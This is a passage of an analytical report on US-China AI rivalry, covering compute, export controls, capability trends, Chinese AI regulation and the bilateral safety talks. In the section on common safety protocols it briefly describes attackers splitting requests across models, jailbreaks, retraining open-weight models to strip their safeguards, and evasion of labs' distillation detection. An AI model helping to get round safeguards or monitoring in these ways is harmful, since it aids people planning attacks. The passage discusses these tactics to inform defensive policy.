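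Chan's description has support even among people who want the United States to win. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), which FDD republished, also says that Beijing is competing to spread AI cheaply rather than to build the best technology, and concludes that China might win. So several contests can still add up to one large one if spreading AI successfully gives a country lasting power over everyone who uses it.

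### The case that compute decides

Supporters of tight controls reply that these contests all depend on compute. CFR's July 2026 podcast with the China analyst Jordan Schneider states this view in its title, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. Chhabra, one of the founders of Global China, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that as companies and governments adopt AI more widely, they need more compute to run it. Labs also need compute to try out new methods for improving efficiency. Once a Chinese lab publishes a good method, American labs can use it on far more chips.

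This is a strong reply on frontier models, and Chan concedes most of it. He told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. The reply is weaker on open-weight models. When an American startup downloads Qwen and runs it on its own Nvidia chips, Alibaba gains a user without needing more chips. Compute also cannot replace data from real factories, which China is well placed to collect.

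America's lead in compute also depends on electricity. Chan cites a forecast that American data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their 2024 demand and about 9 percent of the country's total. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built as much capacity as the entire US grid has. Edelman notes that American companies have announced many more data centers than they are on course to finish. He still favors the United States for pure innovation, mainly because it attracts talent from all over the world. Chan agrees about software but expects China to innovate faster in physical AI.

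### Edelman on "race" as a justification

Edelman thinks that in the United States the race is mostly an after-the-fact rationalization for policies. He believes the idea is more genuine in China. He also doubts that AGI can serve as a finish line, since no one will announce its arrival and a form of it arguably already exists.

Transformer gives many examples of American companies using the idea of a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch.

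These examples don't show that there is no race, because a company can profit from a true claim. Better evidence for Edelman is that two administrations have defined the race differently and used it to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chips so that China wouldn't reach AGI first. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and argued for selling chips to China.

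### Superintelligence and looser controls

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) addresses that disagreement. Its author, Mark MacCarthy, is outside the China Center, and German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* describes him as a nonresident senior fellow at the Center for Technology Innovation, in Brookings' Governance Studies program.

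MacCarthy started from a question posed by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman about whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, then delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and the strictest controls might make sense. MacCarthy accepted that reasoning but thought its premise was false. In February 2026 he wrote that scaling, or improving models with more data, parameters and compute, seemed to have "hit a wall." He expected further progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In that case, he argued, strict controls mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

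It is reasonable to make the value of export controls depend on when transformative AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also does this, distinguishing between arrival in two or three years and arrival in more than a decade. The longer it takes, the more time China has to build its own chips.

Later evidence contradicts the claim of a plateau. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. In November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that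 rate, the length grew between five and six times in the nine months after MacCarthy's article. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where MacCarthy had attributed progress to useful applications, but that progress came largely from better models.

METR's result also makes a lag of a few months more significant. If Chinese models follow the same curve seven months later, they can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as those US models can handle. Hass's "side-by-side" description seems less apt at this pace.

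But METR did not show that superintelligence is close. Models that can complete long software tasks are still some way from surpassing people at everything, and they fail half their attempts at the longest tasks. In August 2026, Fist, Saif Khan (who proposed the equipment controls in 2020) and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there was empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, which is how a small lead might become permanent. MacCarthy also argued that Chinese labs built strong models despite the controls, and that argument doesn't depend on a plateau. So he still has a case for selling H200s, but he can no longer base it on AI having stalled, and by his own reasoning faster progress strengthens the case for strict controls.

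### Slowing down without losing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium. That month Thomas Wright, a Brookings senior fellow, discussed the dispute with Chan and Elham Tabassi, who directs the institution's work on AI and emerging technology, in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). They discussed how real the danger of runaway AI is and whether fear of it distracts from more immediate threats. They also covered government regulation and the stakes of the race with China.

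Chan had already said in June that he wants the United States to keep a lead in a few narrow areas, above all cyber capabilities. He said it would be bad if China got a model like Anthropic's Mythos first and could try it on American defenses. On that view, a pause longer than the American lead would be dangerous in cybersecurity, even if it did little harm in the other contests.

*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a slowdown is possible but says Washington must make a serious effort to make China hold back too. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the usual assumption that China would keep going if the United States slowed down.

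Chinese experts' public statements offer little support for Graylin's view. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts saw both American camps as trying to contain China. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount," according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. But he is an adviser who does not set policy, and he was rejecting a proposal from American companies, not an offer of mutual limits from the US government. Even without an agreement, an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese labs a little, since those that rely on distillation would have fewer new American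 models to learn from.

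## China's AI rules, its global governance proposal and talks with Washington

A mutual slowdown would need an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, and neither China's own AI rules nor its international proposals can substitute for one. The 2023 Interim Measures bind only companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. The Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, is a non-binding diplomatic proposal. Talks with Washington could lead to commitments on both sides, but so far they have led mostly to short statements and more meetings. Brookings' China scholars have written a good deal about the talks but very little about the two Chinese documents.

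### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Measures in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. These providers must uphold "core socialist values," train on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information, label generated images and video, and remove illegal content, including anything that incites subversion of the state. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

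The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab can train a powerful model, and a factory can run one internally, without following them. The April 2023 draft did not explicitly state this exemption. The draft would also have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, which is nearly impossible for data gathered from the internet. The final text requires only that they take effective steps to improve the data. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, a duty to verify users' real identities, and a separate scale of fines.

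Ryan Hass and Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, mentioned these rules in one clause of Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, as evidence that neither country was starting from zero. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers them in slightly more detail. It summarizes a July 2026 discussion, held on condition of anonymity, in which participants noted that Chinese AI law now contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk that international safety reports use.

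For Washington, the main limit of the Measures is that they cover only services offered to the public in China. They don't apply when someone outside China downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it there.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on October 18, 2023, a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. In the official text, China calls for AI that benefits people and always stays under human control. China also asks governments to test AI systems and regulate them according to risk, and major powers to be careful with military AI. Much of this is uncontroversial, and two weeks later China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on the risks of advanced AI.

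In its global governance proposal, China says that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that companies selling AI abroad should respect their customers' national sovereignty and laws. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. The proposal names no country, but its objection to coercive measures plainly covers American export controls. China also calls for developing countries to have a larger voice and for discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI.

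Brookings' China scholars come closest to addressing this subject in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from shortly before the May 2026 summit. In it, Kyle Chan said Xi wants China to lead in shaping global AI governance, from technical standards to risk reduction, and urged the United States not to let China set the terms alone.

China has since proposed a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Speakers at the July discussion were unimpressed. They counted no Western signatories and few African ones, which is awkward for an organization meant to help poorer countries. They thought China had helped those countries more by releasing open-weight models. The speakers are anonymous, so their judgment is hard to weigh, but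 the list of members supports it.

### Webster and Hass's agenda

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their governments immediately described the purpose differently, with the White House mentioning the risks of advanced systems and China's Xinhua news agency mentioning only a dialogue. Webster and Hass also thought the term AI was too broad, since it could mean anything from self-driving cars to facial recognition to a robot apocalypse. In January 2024 they proposed three specific subjects for the talks.

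They thought it was hopeless to ask either country to give up military AI, since both already used it in autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis. They wanted common expectations about testing before deployment and, as an early agreement, an understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also considered data sharing, which could help with climate risks or disease, though governments worry about giving a rival satellite data or human genomes. Some techniques let a developer train a model without seeing the sensitive data, and experts from both countries could write standards that would make governments trust these techniques. Finally, they wanted compatible ways to label or watermark AI-generated content, because labels do little good if each country adopts them alone.

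They left out export controls because the Biden administration would not bargain over chips, and they left out China's domestic surveillance because American criticism of it, "however justified," would not advance the talks.

The governments met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and each did roughly what Webster and Hass had advised against. The American delegation, which Tarun Chhabra helped lead, raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. In *From Geneva*, a July 2026 podcast (Hass and Edelman 2026), Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

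The early win came in November 2024. The two countries have made no comparable joint commitment on data sharing or labeling, and China went ahead with its own mandatory labeling rules in September 2025.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had reached the same position in a Track II dialogue that began in 2019. Hass and Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, described it in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks.

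The two teams met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They agreed that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and obey the laws of war. They also started a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they compared their governments' published definitions of six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems," instead of writing shared ones.

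R. David Edelman, who takes part in the dialogue, explained in Brookings' 2025 collection of short essays why such an obvious promise was worth making. He recalled that around 2020, serious defense officials in each country suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. He credited people outside government with keeping the discussion going when formal contacts had stopped, and quiet diplomacy with speeding it up.

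The order of events fits that story, but the claim of influence rests on accounts by participants. A simpler explanation is that the governments themselves worked on nuclear command and control in 2024, as ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* mentions. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so if the dialogue mattered, it was mainly by helping to persuade Beijing, whose decisions are hardest for outsiders to observe. Edelman says governments can use ideas from Track II dialogues while keeping "total deniability." That makes the dialogues useful but their influence nearly impossible to prove.

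### Kim on rogue actors

Patricia Kim, writing in the same collection, argued that terrorist groups, rogue states and lone attackers are the real unknown, rather than the Chinese or US government. They often have little to lose, so the threat of retaliation may not restrain them. AI could help them build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks that once required a state's resources. Since China and the United States are both possible targets, Kim thinks they should act in parallel, through bilateral safeguards, the UN, and perhaps new export control or monitoring regimes.

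Kim compares AI to nuclear weapons, which frightened the Americans and Soviets into avoiding direct confrontation and eventually into arms control. The comparison is reasonable for two governments that fear an accident, but she overstates the 2024 statement. She describes it as a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the leaders spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. Their statement doesn't rule out AI in early warning, for example, where a false alarm could mislead the human who decides.

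The nuclear comparison mostly fails for rogue actors. As Kim herself notes, nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and complex infrastructure, while AI is far easier to obtain and harder to monitor. Inspectors can't count copies of a downloaded model the way they count missiles. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow both backed to keep other countries from getting the bomb while they enlarged their own arsenals, might be a better precedent, but it also depended on materials that inspectors could track. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large stock of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model, and tracking those chips doesn't help once the developer has released the weights.

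At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman heard calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He pointed out another difference, which is that private companies, with help from universities, invented modern AI, so no state has a monopoly on it to place under inspection. Kim's argument establishes that the two governments share an interest, but it gives much less reason to expect that they could act on it effectively.

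### Chan's common safety protocols

Chan's proposals are narrower and concern how companies deploy their models. In his April 2026 testimony, he warned that a sophisticated attacker could spread requests across American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice the pattern. He also cited findings by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that Chinese models are worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If only one country's models refuse to help with an attack, the attacker can use the other's.

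He therefore suggested that the two countries develop common safety protocols, and the following month he outlined what they might contain. Nonbinding guidelines would set basic limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. The governments would share limited information about attempted misuse, such as suspicious prompts and the kinds of people behind them. An emergency hotline would help them work out who was responsible for an attack before either blamed the other.

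The hotline looks easiest, because neither country has to reveal much until a crisis begins. Information sharing is harder because American labs look for suspicious use partly to catch Chinese labs distilling their models, and explaining what they look for could help those labs avoid detection. Common guidelines would work best for models that companies run on their own servers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. China's labs release many of the strongest open-weight models. Chan told Congress that low trust would make all this "a difficult uphill battle."

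### The 2026 talks

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to revive official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement first, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed it only informally. Semafor reported that Bessent told CNBC the goal was to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. Kim makes a similar argument.

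In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed limits for the talks in July. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without a negotiated deal. They also wanted each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they drew from Geneva. They would exclude export controls, as Webster and Hass would, and also open-source policy.

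Leaving American technology restrictions out of the talks would make the meetings calmer, but it would also give Beijing less reason to make concessions, because Chan expected Xi to seek a "floor" under those restrictions. If rogue actors are the main worry, open-weight models are among the first things the two governments should discuss.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September brought two results on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two items but added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) pointed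 out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no results on testing.

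On paper, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but it is also much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A commander who approves a whole campaign in advance is "involved" in some sense, even if AI then picks every target. Either country's armed forces might prefer that loose reading if they faced a missile barrage like the one Michael O'Hanlon imagined.

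### The case for low expectations

Some people who support the talks are also skeptical of them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing, but called the doubts appropriate and noted that former US officials share them. Semafor reported that others think a dialogue could backfire, and that opinion does not divide neatly by party.

Past arrangements between the two governments give reasons to doubt new ones. ChinaTalk describes an earlier promise by both not to steal commercial secrets by hacking in order to benefit their own companies. That promise depended on judging intent, and neither side trusted the other to do that. A promise about human involvement in military decisions has the same weakness, because an outsider can't see who or what made the decision. Hotlines have also been disappointing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February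 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Meanwhile, the competition has intensified. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

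Wider forums are unlikely to make up for this. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. They also worried that China's new organization and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, would split AI governance into two camps.

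Hass fairly replies that progress in such talks is "very jagged." In seven years of the Track II dialogue, he has seen meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. The September summit brought no breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from the Tsinghua side that practical cooperation can coexist with competition.

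Patient diplomacy is a problem because AI is advancing faster than the talks. The nuclear statement came five years after the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began, and it required neither country to give up anything it is known to have wanted. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete roughly tripled between the Beijing summit in May and the Shenzhen summit in November.
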